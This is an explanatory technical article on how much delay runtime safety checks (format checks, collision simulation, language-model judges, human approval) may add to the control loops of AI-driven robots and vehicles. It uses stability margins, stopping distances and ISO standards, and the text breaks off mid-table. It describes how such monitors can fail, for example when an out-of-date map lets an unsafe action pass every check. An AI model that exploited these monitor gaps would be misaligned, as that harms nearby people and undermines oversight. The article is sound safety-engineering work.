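# Safety checks inside control loops: how much verification time a task can bear

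## How safety checks add delay to a control loop

AI models increasingly choose the actions of robots, vehicles and industrial machines. Some are language models that plan in words, and others are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. These models sometimes propose unsafe actions, so designers put safety checks between the model and the motors. A safety check, which some papers call a validator, a gate or a guardrail, approves, rejects or alters a proposed action before it takes effect. Checking that values fall within set ranges may take a few milliseconds, while getting a person's approval may take several seconds. When checks run one after another, their times add up. The machine and everything around it keep moving during the checks, so an action that was safe when the model proposed it can be dangerous by the time the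 last check approves it.

A robot's safety checks usually have to run before it moves, and the time they take leaves it less time to react. A software agent that writes code can work in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer where its mistakes do little harm. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), which describes an experimental robot agent called Thea, points out that no sandbox contains a physical action and that many physical actions are irreversible.

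### The loop and its clocks

A control loop is the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, in which each action changes what the machine senses next. For example, when a robot arm puts a mug on a shelf, cameras and joint sensors measure the scene, a model selects the next movement, a controller turns it into motor commands, and new measurements show where the mug went. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) organize *Physical AI*, their survey of robots that learn, around this cycle. They use it to explain a problem that chatbots do not have. The arm and the mug keep moving during sensing and computation, so a target that was right when the camera took its picture may be out of date before the arm gets there.

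The control period is the time between two successive commands. A loop that issues 50 commands a second has a period of 20 ms. A deadline is the latest moment at which a result is still useful, and it is set by the physical situation, not the computer. For example, a mobile robot has to stop before it hits an obstacle, and an arm has to correct its grip before it damages the object. Engineers call a deadline hard if a single miss counts as a system failure, as in a pacemaker, and soft if a late result only loses some of its value, as with a video frame. "Real-time" computing means computing that meets its deadlines, which being fast on average does not guarantee.

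The planning horizon is how far ahead in time a plan sets or predicts what the machine will do. Planners usually replace a plan well before its horizon ends.

### Layers by timescale

A single control loop rarely runs a whole machine. An aircraft needs many small corrections a second to stay stable, but its route can stay unchanged for much longer. In *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024) describe a layered arrangement that engineers repeatedly adopt. Feedback control runs fastest at the bottom, trajectory planning runs at a moderate rate above it, and decision making, which sets the mission's goals, runs slowest at the top. The rates differ partly because the layers have different amounts of computation to do. Stabilising a machine leaves only enough time to compute simple formulas for each command, while a planner that looks far ahead has a larger problem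 that it cannot solve hundreds of times a second.

An older design has figures for each layer. Albus (2002), in *4D/RCS A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, set out a hierarchy for the US Army's experimental driverless vehicles. Its lower layers look like this:

| Layer | Albus's name | What it plans | Planning horizon | Time between plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
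| Motor control | Servo | Output to each actuator | 50 ms | 5 ms |
| Motor control | Primitive | Steering and velocity | 500 ms | 50 ms |
| Trajectory | Subsystem | Paths clear of obstacles | 5 s | 500 ms |
| Task | Vehicle | What to do about the objects that matter | 1 min | 5 s |
| Mission | Section | Tasks relative to nearby objects | 10 min | Longer than 5 s |

In every row with both figures, the horizon is ten or twelve times the interval between plans, so each layer uses roughly the first tenth of a plan before replacing it. The first three rows are better supported than the last two because the test vehicles ran the servo, primitive and subsystem layers, while the layers with minute and ten-minute horizons were designed but not built.

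Current machines follow the same pattern. *Introducing Helix 02*, the humanoid-robot maker Figure's announcement of its control system, describes one network that handles balance and contact at 1,000 commands a second, another that produces joint targets at 200 a second, and a slower model above them that interprets the scene and sequences the behaviour. A check that takes 50 ms would delay fifty of the fastest network's commands. The same check would take up a hundredth of the 5 s between replans in Albus's task layer.

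### One action through a chain of checks

Suppose a warehouse robot is told to "move to the target pallet", and its planner proposes a short drive down an aisle. The proposal might go through five checks before the robot moves.

A format check comes first because it is quick. In *PhyAgentOS* (2026), an operating system for robot agents, one component checks every action just before transmission. It confirms that the data have the right type and dimensions and contain no infinite or undefined values. It then checks that the action stays within limits on joint reach, workspace, velocity, acceleration and command duration, and that no one has pressed the emergency stop. Other tests, such as whether the required sensors are present and the control frequencies agree, run only once, before a session starts, so they add no delay while the robot is moving.

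A robot moving at a velocity within limits can still hit a trolley that is about to cross the aisle. A third check therefore simulates the action forward from the current state and looks for a collision. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review by the head of a company in this field, classifies such simulations under "temporal validity", which concerns whether an action is safe over the whole relevant period and not only at its first instant.

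Some dangers can't be detected by checking a number against a limit. For example, a robot arm might move smoothly while putting a metal bowl in a microwave oven. Designers therefore add a language model, or a model that also reads images, to judge what the action means. One such module, ThinkSafe, intercepts each action of a household robot and evaluates its potential harm. *RoboSafe* (2025) compares a newer guardrail with ThinkSafe.

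The last check is human approval, which is also by far the slowest. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate software layer that admits or refuses each action, compares it with a written policy, monitors its execution and lets a human override it. The paper notes that an action acceptable in simulation may need approval in a space the robot shares with people. In a test of 50 interventions on a simulated warehouse robot, *CT-SAFR* (Temel, 2026) recorded a mean response time of 4.7 s with a purpose-built display, down from 12.3 s.

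A chain of checks releases an action only if every check approves it. *LabEvolver* (2026), a system for robots in chemistry and biology laboratories, combines three verdicts with a logical "and": the call is well formed, it fits the experiment's current stage, and it is physically feasible. The second check stops the robot from picking up a pH meter while its arm still holds a test tube. Because the order of checks doesn't affect the result of a logical "and", they could all run at once if none needs another's output. If they run in sequence, a rejected action waits only until the first refusal, but an approved action waits for the combined time of all the checks.

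Approval of this kind is run-time certification, in which a chain of checks approves one particular action or plan while the system is operating. Product certification takes place before sale, when an assessor examines a design, its tests and its documents, often against a published standard such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots, so it adds no delay to the control loop. Or states explicitly that run-time checks do not replace standards, controller design or product certification. The two kinds of certification are still related, because an assessor cannot list in advance every action an AI model will propose and so has good reason to ask how the chain behaves, including how long it takes.

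### The ageing observation

Every check in the chain judges the action against some picture of the world, and unless something refreshes that picture it dates from before the first check began. Gao and colleagues separate the time a system needs to produce a result from the age of the observation when the action finally starts. With a chain of checks in between, that age is

$$A = t_{\text{plan}} + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n + t_{\text{wait}}$$

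where $t_{\text{plan}}$ runs from the observation to the planner's proposal, $c_1$ to $c_n$ are the times of the checks, and $t_{\text{wait}}$ is any further wait before the controller receives the command. The actuators' own delay comes on top. Each millisecond of checking makes the observation one millisecond older, whatever the check was for.

The harm from this delay depends on how fast the scene changes. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers about 65 cm in 462 ms, enough to step out from behind a rack into an aisle that was empty in the last image. An image of a parked pallet is still accurate after half a second. Or describes a failure that begins when an out-of-date map shows free space where there is an obstacle. The planner proposes a shortcut through that space, the check on meaning passes because the request is harmless, and the low-level controller accepts the command because it relies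 on the same map. The robot drives into the obstacle even though no component has crashed. More checks of this kind would not have helped, because each would have used the same map. Thea's designers partly address this problem by taking a fresh distance reading immediately before the robot moves.

Conditions can also change after an action has begun. In 1,000 simulated trials, Qin and colleagues found that methods that filter actions only before execution detected none of the violations that arose during it, while their own continuous monitoring detected 61.3 per cent. The filtering methods stop checking when the movement starts, so their approval doesn't cover anything that changes after that point.

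### A robot with four checks

The running example is a wheeled warehouse robot that drives at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². Its sensors reach 3 m ahead, and it must stop 0.5 m short of any obstacle. Sensing and actuation together take 0.1 s, and planning takes another 0.1 s.

Its four checks take 462 ms in sequence, based on the times Temel reports. The first examines the structure of the planner's reasoning (12 ms), and the second compares the action with physical limits (45 ms). The third has a language model reason through the decision five times and measures how far the answers agree (380 ms). The fourth prepares a summary for a human operator (25 ms), but the robot does not wait for a reply. Treating these times as fixed is the simplest way to begin, although real times vary from one run to the next.

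| Stage | Time | Distance driven at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and actuation | 100 ms | 0.20 m |
| Planning | 100 ms | 0.20 m |
| Four checks in sequence | 462 ms | 0.92 m |
| Total | 662 ms | 1.32 m |

The checks account for 70 per cent of the delay between observation and effect. The robot travels 1.32 m before it begins to brake for something new in view, compared with 40 cm without the checks. If it also had to wait 4.7 s for a person while still moving, it would cover 9.4 m, about three times its sensor range.

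In Albus's hierarchy, a 462 ms chain takes more than ninety servo periods, nearly the whole interval between plans at the trajectory layer, and less than a tenth of that interval at the task layer. It is far too slow for the servo layer but barely noticeable at the task layer.

### Latency and throughput

Latency is how long one action waits, and throughput is how many actions the system checks per second. Improving throughput can leave latency unchanged, and published speed-ups often concern throughput.

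Suppose the example robot gets a separate processor for each check, so that a new action can enter the first check while an earlier one is still in the third. The slowest check then limits the rate, and the chain finishes an action every 380 ms instead of every 462 ms, which raises throughput from 2.2 to 2.6 actions a second. Adding a second copy of the slowest check and alternating actions between the two would double that to 5.3 a second. Each action still waits 462 ms, and the robot still drives 0.92 m during the wait. Throughput does matter to safety if proposals arrive faster than the chain can finish them, because they then queue, and the time in the queue adds to their latency.

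A model's action rate can improve far more than its response time. Gao and colleagues cite OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model whose developers made it predict several actions at once instead of producing them piece by piece. The time for one request fell from 0.240 to 0.073 s, a factor of 3.3, while the output rose from 4.2 to 109.7 actions a second, a factor of 26. Multiplying each rate by its request time shows that the old version returned one action per request and the new one returns eight, all based on the same image. In another of the survey's examples, a robot takes 100 ms to compute a plan, then executes its actions 20 ms apart. The observation is 100 ms old at the first action, 120 ms at the second and 140 ms at the third, although the robot issues 50 commands a second throughout. A designer given a supplier's figure of 50 or 100 actions a second therefore still needs to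 know how old the observation is when each action starts.

A designer with a chain like this one would naturally start by setting the delay budget, the longest time from observation to effect that keeps the task safe, and dividing it among sensing, planning, checks and actuation. Without that figure, the designer can't tell whether 462 ms is too long. The next step is to measure the checks, including slow cases, on the hardware that will run them. If they exceed their share of the budget, the designer can run some in parallel or put them in a better order. The designer can then hide part of the remaining delay by checking the next stretch of motion while the machine carries out the previous one, or by keeping only a fast check inside the loop and moving the slow ones to a layer above. The delay that still remains determines whether the task is slow enough for checks in sequence.

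## Working out how much delay the task can bear

A designer can work out a delay budget before choosing any checks, because the budget depends on the machine and its surroundings. Delay does harm in two main ways. A feedback loop that reacts too late begins to oscillate, and a moving machine that reacts too late runs out of room to stop. Safety standards add timing rules of their own for machines near people, road vehicles and process plants. The procedure is to compute each limit that applies, take the smallest, and subtract the time that sensing, planning and actuation need:

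$$C_{\max} = \min(T_{\text{stability}},\ T_{\text{distance}},\ T_{\text{standard}}) - t_{\text{sense}} - t_{\text{plan}} - t_{\text{act}}$$

$C_{\max}$ is the longest time the whole chain of checks may take. The limits can be compared only if each is measured from the observation to the moment the action takes effect. Some standards measure from a fault, or until the machine is at rest, so the designer has to convert those times first.

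### Stability

Suppose a robot drifts to the left of its path and the controller steers it right. If the correction arrives late, the robot may already have crossed to the right of the path, and the correction pushes it further right. The next late correction pushes it too far left. With enough delay, the swings grow instead of dying out.

The delay margin is the extra delay at which a loop reaches this point. It depends on how fast the loop reacts and how much lag it already has. Engineers measure the speed by the crossover frequency $\omega_c$, the frequency at which a disturbance comes back the same size after one trip round the loop. They measure the lag as an angle, with 360° for a full cycle. At 180° of lag, a correction adds to the error it should remove. The phase margin $\varphi_m$ is 180° minus the lag at the crossover frequency, so a loop with 135° of lag there has a phase margin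 of 45°.

A delay of $\tau$ seconds adds $\omega\tau$ radians of lag at frequency $\omega$ and leaves the size of the signal alone. The loop therefore reaches the edge of stability when

$$\tau = \frac{\varphi_m}{\omega_c}$$

with the phase margin in radians. For a phase margin of 45°, or 0.785 radians, this gives:

| Crossover frequency | Delay margin | A 462 ms chain inside the loop |
|---|---|---|
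| 100 rad/s | 8 ms | About 59 times too long |
| 10 rad/s | 79 ms | About 6 times too long |
| 1 rad/s | 785 ms | Fits, if other delays are small |

A digital controller adds an easily overlooked delay because it holds each command until the next one is ready. The command in force is on average half a control period old, so the loop behaves roughly as if it had that much extra delay. At 50 commands a second, the hold adds 10 ms, which is more than the whole delay margin of the loop at 100 rad/s.

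The hold matters even more when slow checks set the control period. The example robot takes 662 ms from observation to effect. If it starts each cycle only after finishing the last, its control period is also 662 ms, and the hold adds another 331 ms. The total of 993 ms exceeds the 785 ms margin at 1 rad/s, although 662 ms alone would fit. A loop that corrects the robot's course more gently, with a crossover frequency of 0.5 rad/s and the same phase margin, can bear 1.57 s of delay. Subtracting the hold leaves about 1.24 s for everything from sensing to actuation.

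The half-period rule is an approximation that gets worse as the period grows. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, use an exact model for linear systems:

$$x[k+1] = \Phi x[k] + \Gamma_1(D)\,u[k-1] + \Gamma_0(D)\,u[k]$$

Here $x$ is the state of the machine, $u$ is the command and $D$ is the delay from sensor to actuator, which may be as long as one control period. The previous command acts for the first $D$ seconds of each period and the new one acts for the rest. The matrices $\Gamma_1$ and $\Gamma_0$, which depend on $D$, weight the previous and new commands respectively. A designer can put the chain's delay into this equation and test directly whether the state settles.

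A loop becomes unstable when added delay reaches the delay margin, so a sensible budget uses only part of that margin. Loops with a small phase margin are stable but keep swinging for a long time after each disturbance, so designers often aim for 45° to 60°. If a loop with a 60° phase margin at 10 rad/s has to keep 45°, it can lose only 15°, which allows 26 ms of added delay, although it would not become unstable until 105 ms.

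A task with a comfortable margin can still be unsafe. Xu and colleagues point out that a stable vehicle can swerve out of its lane before it settles, so they also measure how far the machine strays from its ideal path over a limited time and compare that distance with the room available.

### Distance to the hazard

A machine moving at speed $v$ travels $vT$ during its total delay $T$, and then another $v^2/2a$ while it brakes at a deceleration of $a$. Both distances have to fit into the free distance $d$:

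$$\frac{v^2}{2a} + vT \le d$$

For the example robot, $d$ is its 3 m sensor range minus the 0.5 m it must keep clear, or 2.5 m. Braking from 2 m/s takes 1 m, and the remaining 1.5 m allows a total delay of 750 ms. Sensing, planning and actuation use 200 ms of this, which leaves 550 ms for checks. The 462 ms chain fits with 88 ms to spare.

This calculation assumes that the command to brake waits for the whole chain, like any other action. If the robot can brake without waiting for approval, the checks no longer use up stopping distance in this way.

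The calculation also assumes a stationary obstacle and brakes that perform as expected. With a heavy load or a dusty floor, the deceleration might fall to 1.5 m/s². Braking would then take 1.33 m, and only 0.38 s would remain for checks, which is too little for the chain. The designer should use the lowest deceleration the robot will have in service.

When the time for checks is fixed, the designer can solve the same inequality for the highest safe speed:

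$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(aT)^2 + 2ad} - aT$$

Some checks on mobile robots are far slower than the example chain. In *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a robot with a small onboard computer used a language model to classify hazards. Across 88 samples, the result took 6 to 51 s to appear, and 20 s on average. The slower results typically arrived after the robot had acted. The table shows how fast the example robot could drive if it had to wait for various checks.

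| Checks | Time for checks | Total delay | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 s | 0.20 s | 2.8 m/s |
| The four checks | 0.46 s | 0.66 s | 2.1 m/s |
| A slower chain | 2 s | 2.2 s | 1.0 m/s |
| The four checks and a human reply | 5.2 s | 5.4 s | 0.46 m/s |
| Average hazard classification | 20 s | 20.2 s | 0.12 m/s |

A 2 s chain halves the robot's working speed. With the 20 s classifier, the robot would take more than eight seconds to move one metre, so a designer would be unlikely to run that check before every movement.

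The chain must also meet the budget in its slow cases. The 462 ms that Temel reports is a 95th percentile, so roughly one approval in twenty takes longer, and the example robot has only 88 ms to spare. *COLA* (2023) shortened the slowest computing times of two automated driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, and counted how often the cars failed to keep a safe distance from other vehicles in simulated traffic. The count fell by 72.7 per cent with Apollo and by 47.3 per cent with Autoware. Many of these violations ended without a collision, but they show that occasional delays can use up a safety distance.

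### Times and distances set by standards

For machines that could injure someone who walks up to them, the basic rule is in ISO 13855, which covers the positioning of safeguards such as light curtains and laser scanners. The safeguard has to be far enough from the hazard that the machine becomes safe before a person can reach it. The safety-equipment maker Pilz gives the current formula in *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*:

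$$S = K T + D_{DS} + Z$$

$S$ is the separation distance and $K$ is the speed at which a person approaches, 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a reaching arm. $D_{DS}$ covers how far someone can reach past the safeguard before it reacts, and $Z$ covers measurement errors and similar effects. ISO's standard *Safety of machinery* (2024) defines $T$ as the time from the sensor's response until the intended reduction in risk, so $T$ includes the braking time for a machine that has to stop. When $T$ is measured, Pilz says to use the highest of ten measurements.

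DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the German accident insurers, applies the formula to a robot cell with a response time of 0.3 s. A person walks 480 mm in that time. A sensor that can detect objects 70 mm across would miss an outstretched arm, which adds 850 mm, and two allowances for detection add 120 mm. The boundary of the monitored zone must therefore be 1.45 m from the hazard. If the stop command also had to pass through the 462 ms chain, the person would walk another 0.74 m, raising the required distance to 2.19 m.

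Solving the formula for $T$ gives the longest time allowed for a given distance. With 2 m available in the same cell, $T$ can be at most 0.64 s. The existing equipment uses 0.3 s of this, which leaves 0.34 s for any checks on the way to the stop, too little for the 462 ms chain.

Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, measured how neural-network delays affect the separation distance between a person and a robot arm. A camera watched the space around the arm, and one of four networks located any person in the image. The robot's controller flashed a light bulb, and the researchers timed how long the system took to capture the flash, process the image and slow the arm. They repeated the test for 300 s with each network. The fastest network took at most 305 ms and the slowest at most 812 ms. At a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, these delays add 0.49 m and 1.30 m to the separation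 distance.

The slowest network nevertheless gave the shortest average work cycle, 22.8 s compared with 27.0 s for a conventional laser scanner. It located individual parts of the body more precisely, which made up for some of the distance lost to delay. The test involved one person and one task, so it is weak evidence about other workplaces. The longest delay seen in 300 s could also be exceeded in longer use. Bricher and Müller note that the functional-safety standards require worst-case times that allow for hardware faults and communication delays.

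When the robot also moves towards the person, both speeds count. Engineers call the method for this case speed and separation monitoring. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) writes out the required distance as

$$S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

where $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, $T_r$ is the reaction time, $T_s$ is the stopping time and $S_s$ is the robot's stopping distance. $C$ is the reach allowance, and the two $Z$ terms cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. Every extra second of reaction time adds $v_h + v_r$ metres. The paper's example has a hand approaching at 0.8 m/s, a robot arm moving at 0.3 m/s and a reaction time of 80 ms. With steady braking the distance comes to about 0.35 m. A 462 ms chain before the stop would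 add 0.51 m and more than double it.

These formulas now matter more in certification. They used to be in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, but Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 moved them into a binding annex of its second part, which covers the integration of robots into workplaces. The new edition also requires the documentation to state the response times of safety functions, so an assessor can expect a figure for any check that is part of one. ISO 10218-2 excludes mobile platforms, so a wheeled robot like the example falls under other rules, such as ISO 3691-4 for driverless industrial trucks.

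The physics is the same for the wheeled robot, and a walking person changes its budget drastically. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) derives the highest safe speed of a robot from its current separation from a person. Written for the free distance $d$, the relation is

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT)^2 + 2ad} - aT - v_h$$

At 2 m/s the example robot takes 1 s and 1 m to brake. Someone walking towards it covers 1.6 m in that time, so together they need 2.6 m, more than the 2.5 m available, even if the robot reacts instantly. The robot would have to stay below about 1.6 m/s without checks, and below about 0.86 m/s with the 462 ms chain. The budget of 0.55 s at 2 m/s therefore holds only for stationary obstacles.

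In some machines the stop itself uses up most of the response time. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, itemised the time between a person crossing a light curtain and a two-legged robot standing still:

| Stage | Longest time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 10 ms |
| Safety controller processes it | 40 ms |
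| Radio link carries the command | 39 ms in normal use, 192 ms before the watchdog acts |
| Robot receives the command | 20 ms |
| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 1,000 ms |

The last stage takes so long because a robot in mid-step has to put its foot down before it can stand still. Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 s, which matches the sum if the radio link takes 39 ms. But a watchdog timer lets the link stay silent for up to 192 ms before it triggers a stop, which raises the sum to 1.27 s. The longer value seems better for a budget, because when the researchers cut the connection in twelve trials, the robot took between 0.5 and 1.3 s to stand still. At walking speed, the robot travels about 25 cm in the extra time.

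ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Detecting the fault and reacting to it must together take less than this interval. Suppose a steering fault pushes a car sideways at 1 m/s and the next lane is 0.4 m away, so the interval is 400 ms. If detection takes 100 ms and the corrective action takes 150 ms, any check in between must take less than 150 ms. An AI model that proposes a bad manoeuvre while working as designed has no fault in the ISO 26262 sense, but the designer can do the same calculation starting from the bad proposal.

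Industrial plants such as refineries use a similar quantity, the process safety time, which is the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event, again assuming that no safety function acts. A common rule of thumb allows the safety function half of this time. If a tank would overflow ten minutes after its inlet valve sticks open, detecting the fault, running the checks and closing a second valve can take five minutes in total. The example chain would use less than a hundredth of those five minutes, leaving time to ask a person as well.

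### Budgets that change with the state

All these limits depend on speed, distance and surroundings, which change while the machine works. The inequality for stopping distance gives a total delay of $T = d/v - v/2a$. For the example robot, after subtracting 0.2 s for sensing, planning and actuation, the time left for checks is:

| Speed | Obstacle comes into view at 3 m | Obstacle comes into view at 2 m |
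|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 2.05 s | 1.05 s |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.09 s | 0.43 s |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.55 s | 0.05 s |
| 2.5 m/s | 0.18 s | None |

Halving the speed from 2 m/s to 1 m/s nearly quadruples the time available for checks on an open stretch. Where a rack hides part of the view, the 462 ms chain is already slightly too slow at 1.5 m/s. Xu and colleagues note more generally that the same delay can be safe in one environment and unsafe in another.

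*Physics-Aware Mixed-Criticality Systems Design via End-to-End Verification of CPS* (Wilson, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a car on a racetrack that must respond within 10 ms on a straight and within 8 ms on a bend. A designer who sets one limit for the whole track has to use 8 ms everywhere. These figures are only illustrative, but the researchers also simulated a car whose controller took up to 130 ms to respond. It crashed at high speed. When they cut the response time to 91 ms whenever the car strayed too far from the centreline, it got round the track safely. It needed the faster response for an average of only 1.5 s in every 100 s.

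The simulation supports the claim that a car's response time can exceed the track's overall limit most of the time if the car responds faster when it gets into difficulty. It doesn't yet show that a designer can calculate a separate limit for each part of a track, because the 91 ms limit applied to the whole track. Wilson and colleagues propose a way to do this. The designer divides the environment into zones, finds the longest safe response time in each, and defines faster modes for the computer, for example by suspending less important tasks. A monitoring program then checks the expected path and switches modes early enough for the change to take effect before the machine enters a more demanding zone.

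Other designs work out the limit while the machine is moving. *SEO* (2023) uses a vehicle's distance and angle to an obstacle to find how long the vehicle will remain safe. Because that calculation would be slow on the road, the vehicle looks up precomputed results in a table. A car heading straight for a nearby obstacle gets a shorter deadline than one with more room.

A robot can also keep its delay constant and change its speed. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells in which a laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest person. The robot runs at normal speed when the outer warning zone is clear, slows proportionally as someone comes closer, and stops when the person enters the inner zone.

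A fixed budget based on the worst case is easier to defend to an assessor than a variable one, because there is only one number to verify and no monitor that might assess the situation incorrectly. If the chain fits the worst-case budget, a variable one brings little benefit. Otherwise the fixed budget slows the machine or rules out useful checks, and pessimistic assumptions can also cause needless stops. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, attribute unnecessary halts in standard separation monitoring to assumptions such as a constant human speed. Their alternative uses the person's measured acceleration to predict how close the person and the robot will come while the robot stops.

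A variable budget relies on those measurements being right. The robot uses an ageing observation to decide how long it can wait. If an out-of-date map shows an obstructed aisle as clear, the robot will allow its checks too much time when it has the least to spare. Changing to a faster mode or a lower speed also takes time. Suppose the example robot must slow from 2 m/s to 1 m/s before a crossing where it can see only 2 m ahead. If the command to slow down takes the usual 662 ms, the robot travels 1.32 m before it begins to brake and another 0.75 m while braking, so it must recognise the crossing at least 2.1 m in advance.

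A small number of modes with fixed limits avoids much of this difficulty. *Energy-Efficient Adaptive System Reconfiguration for Dynamic Deadlines in Autonomous Driving* (2021) does this for deadlines that change with a car's speed. It divides the range of deadlines into modes, and each mode guarantees the shortest deadline in its part of the range. An assessor then has to verify only a few numbers and the transitions between them. This suits a warehouse because the crossings and blind corners are on a floor plan. The robot could drive at 2 m/s in closed aisles with a clear view and at 1 m/s near crossings, using the lower speed whenever its position is uncertain. Where people may walk towards it, the limit must be below 0.86 m/s if the brake command has to wait for the full chain.

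## Measuring how long the checks take

At 2 m/s, with only stationary obstacles ahead, the example robot has 550 ms for its checks. The designer has to time a chain of checks on the robot itself to find out whether it fits within that limit. Published times are a poor substitute because researchers often time one component alone, on a fast computer running no other programs.

### What to time

The interval to measure starts when a sensor takes its reading and ends when the machine physically responds. It includes the planner, every check, the messages between them, time in queues and any retries. A designer can capture all of this by attaching the time of the observation to each proposed action and having every component log when it receives the action and passes it on. An accelerometer or a separate camera can show when the machine starts to brake. If the components run on different computers,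 the designer also has to synchronise their clocks. The log then shows the total time for each action and how long each stage took.

Passing a request to a safety check can take longer than the check itself. Qin and colleagues found that the policy checks in their software layer took under 0.72 µs in 99 per cent of cases. They note that a real robot would also have to pass each request through ROS 2, the message-passing software that many robots use, which typically takes 100 to 500 µs. That is more than a hundred times as long as the check, but still short compared with most control periods.

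Adding up component times can also underestimate the total. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a robot that predicts the outcomes of 16 candidate actions before choosing one. When the prediction runs on a nearby server, encoding the images takes 19 ms, the 16 predictions take 7 ms each, and the network adds 9 ms, for a sum of 140 ms. The measured time for a whole decision was 165 ms, and rounding explains only part of the difference.

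Every figure also needs a stated start and end point. Zhong and colleagues report that 0.4 per cent of decisions exceeded a 300 ms limit and that the slowest 1 per cent took at least 310 ms. The two figures can't both describe the same interval, so an assessor would have to ask which interval each one covers.

How long a check takes depends on the computer as well as the program. In *SLoSa*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran three small language models that write plans for robots. On a desktop graphics processor, the models typically took 6 to 8 s to write a plan. On a Jetson Orin, a low-power computer built for robots, they took 16 to 22 s, about 2.7 times as long. If the example robot's language-model check slowed down by the same factor, it would take about 1 s instead of 380 ms, and the chain would no longer fit in the time available.

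Other programs on the same computer can slow the checks too. *Exploring the Dynamic Scheduling Space of Real-Time Generative AI Applications* (2025) found that a language model could occupy a shared chip for so long that other models missed their deadlines. Prioritizing the models with deadlines starved the language model instead, which doesn't help if the language model is one of the checks. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) reviews tests in which the delay of periodic messages grew linearly when the computer was under stress.

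Wireless links lose packets and have to resend them. *Probabilistic Latency Analysis of the Data Distribution Service in ROS 2* (2025) predicts the resulting delays with an average error under 2 per cent across 270 test scenarios. Its model leaves out overflowing queues, which can make delays grow without limit. A test on an idle computer with a clear radio channel therefore gives a result close to the best case.

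### The CT-SAFR measurements

The example robot's 462 ms comes from CT-SAFR, the chain that Temel tested on a simulated warehouse robot. The times are 95th percentiles (p95). Tail latency is the time taken in the slowest few per cent of cases.

| Layer | What it does | p95 time | Problems detected | Safe proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Looks for circular or unsupported steps in the planner's reasoning | 12 ms | 98.7% | 1.2% |
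| Physical | Tests the action against limits on distance, speed and load | 45 ms | 99.8% | 0.3% |
| Semantic | Samples five lines of reasoning and compares their conclusions | 380 ms | 94.2% | 3.1% |
| Interpretability | Prepares a display for a human operator | 25 ms | 94.0% | – |
| All four | | 462 ms | 96.4% | 4.6% |

Each layer's detection rate covers only its own kind of problem, and the combined rate weights the four by how common each kind is. Temel tested the chain on 500 scenarios: 300 ordinary tasks, 125 edge cases and 75 deliberate attempts to cause errors. In a further 1,000 simulated hours of operation, the share of unsafe outputs fell from 18.3 to 2.4 per cent, near misses fell from 47 to 6, and emergency stops fell from 23 to 4. The share of tasks the robot completed rose from 91.2 to 94.7 per cent, because the checks caught errors before they led to failures.

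Temel describes a latency below 500 ms as suitable for real-time robotic control, but whether it is suitable depends on the task. The chain fits the example robot's budget for stationary obstacles but exceeds its budget for a person walking towards it. The chain is also about six times too long for a feedback loop with a delay margin of 79 ms.

The 462 ms also excludes the time the planner needs to write its reasoning and the 4.7 s an operator takes to respond. The 96.4 per cent detection rate requires waiting for that response, because it includes the human operators' accuracy, the 94.0 per cent in the fourth row. A robot that moves after 462 ms has only the three automatic layers, which by Temel's weighting catch about 82 per cent of all problems.

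The semantic layer's 380 ms depends on short answers. Prahlad, Fan and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Driving Coach*, timed a language model of similar size on a newer graphics processor. The model took up to 250 ms to write at most 30 tokens (word fragments). At that speed, 380 ms is enough for a sentence or two. The time also depends on the number of samples. Temel's robot draws its five samples in parallel, but ten samples took 760 ms, exactly twice as long, so the processor had no spare capacity.

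For routine tasks, CT-SAFR runs only the structural and physical layers, which take 57 ms and would leave the example robot almost half a second to spare. Skipping the semantic layer reduces safety. When Temel removed it for all tasks, 12.7 per cent of outputs were unsafe. The rate for routine tasks alone may be lower. The figure is only a rough guide in any case, because the physical layer by itself left just 9.3 per cent unsafe, and adding the structural layer, which can only reject actions, should not raise that rate.

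### Why percentiles do not add

The 462 ms total is the sum of the four p95 values, but the p95 of a chain of checks generally isn't the sum of the individual p95s.

Suppose a chain has three independent checks, each of which takes 100 ms in 96 per cent of cases and 1,000 ms otherwise. Each check has a p95 of 100 ms, so the sum is 300 ms. The chain takes 300 ms only if all three checks are fast, which happens in $0.96^3$, or 88.5 per cent, of cases:

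| Slow checks | Share of actions | Time for the chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 300 ms |
| One | 11.1% | 1,200 ms |
| Two | 0.46% | 2,100 ms |
| Three | 0.006% | 3,000 ms |

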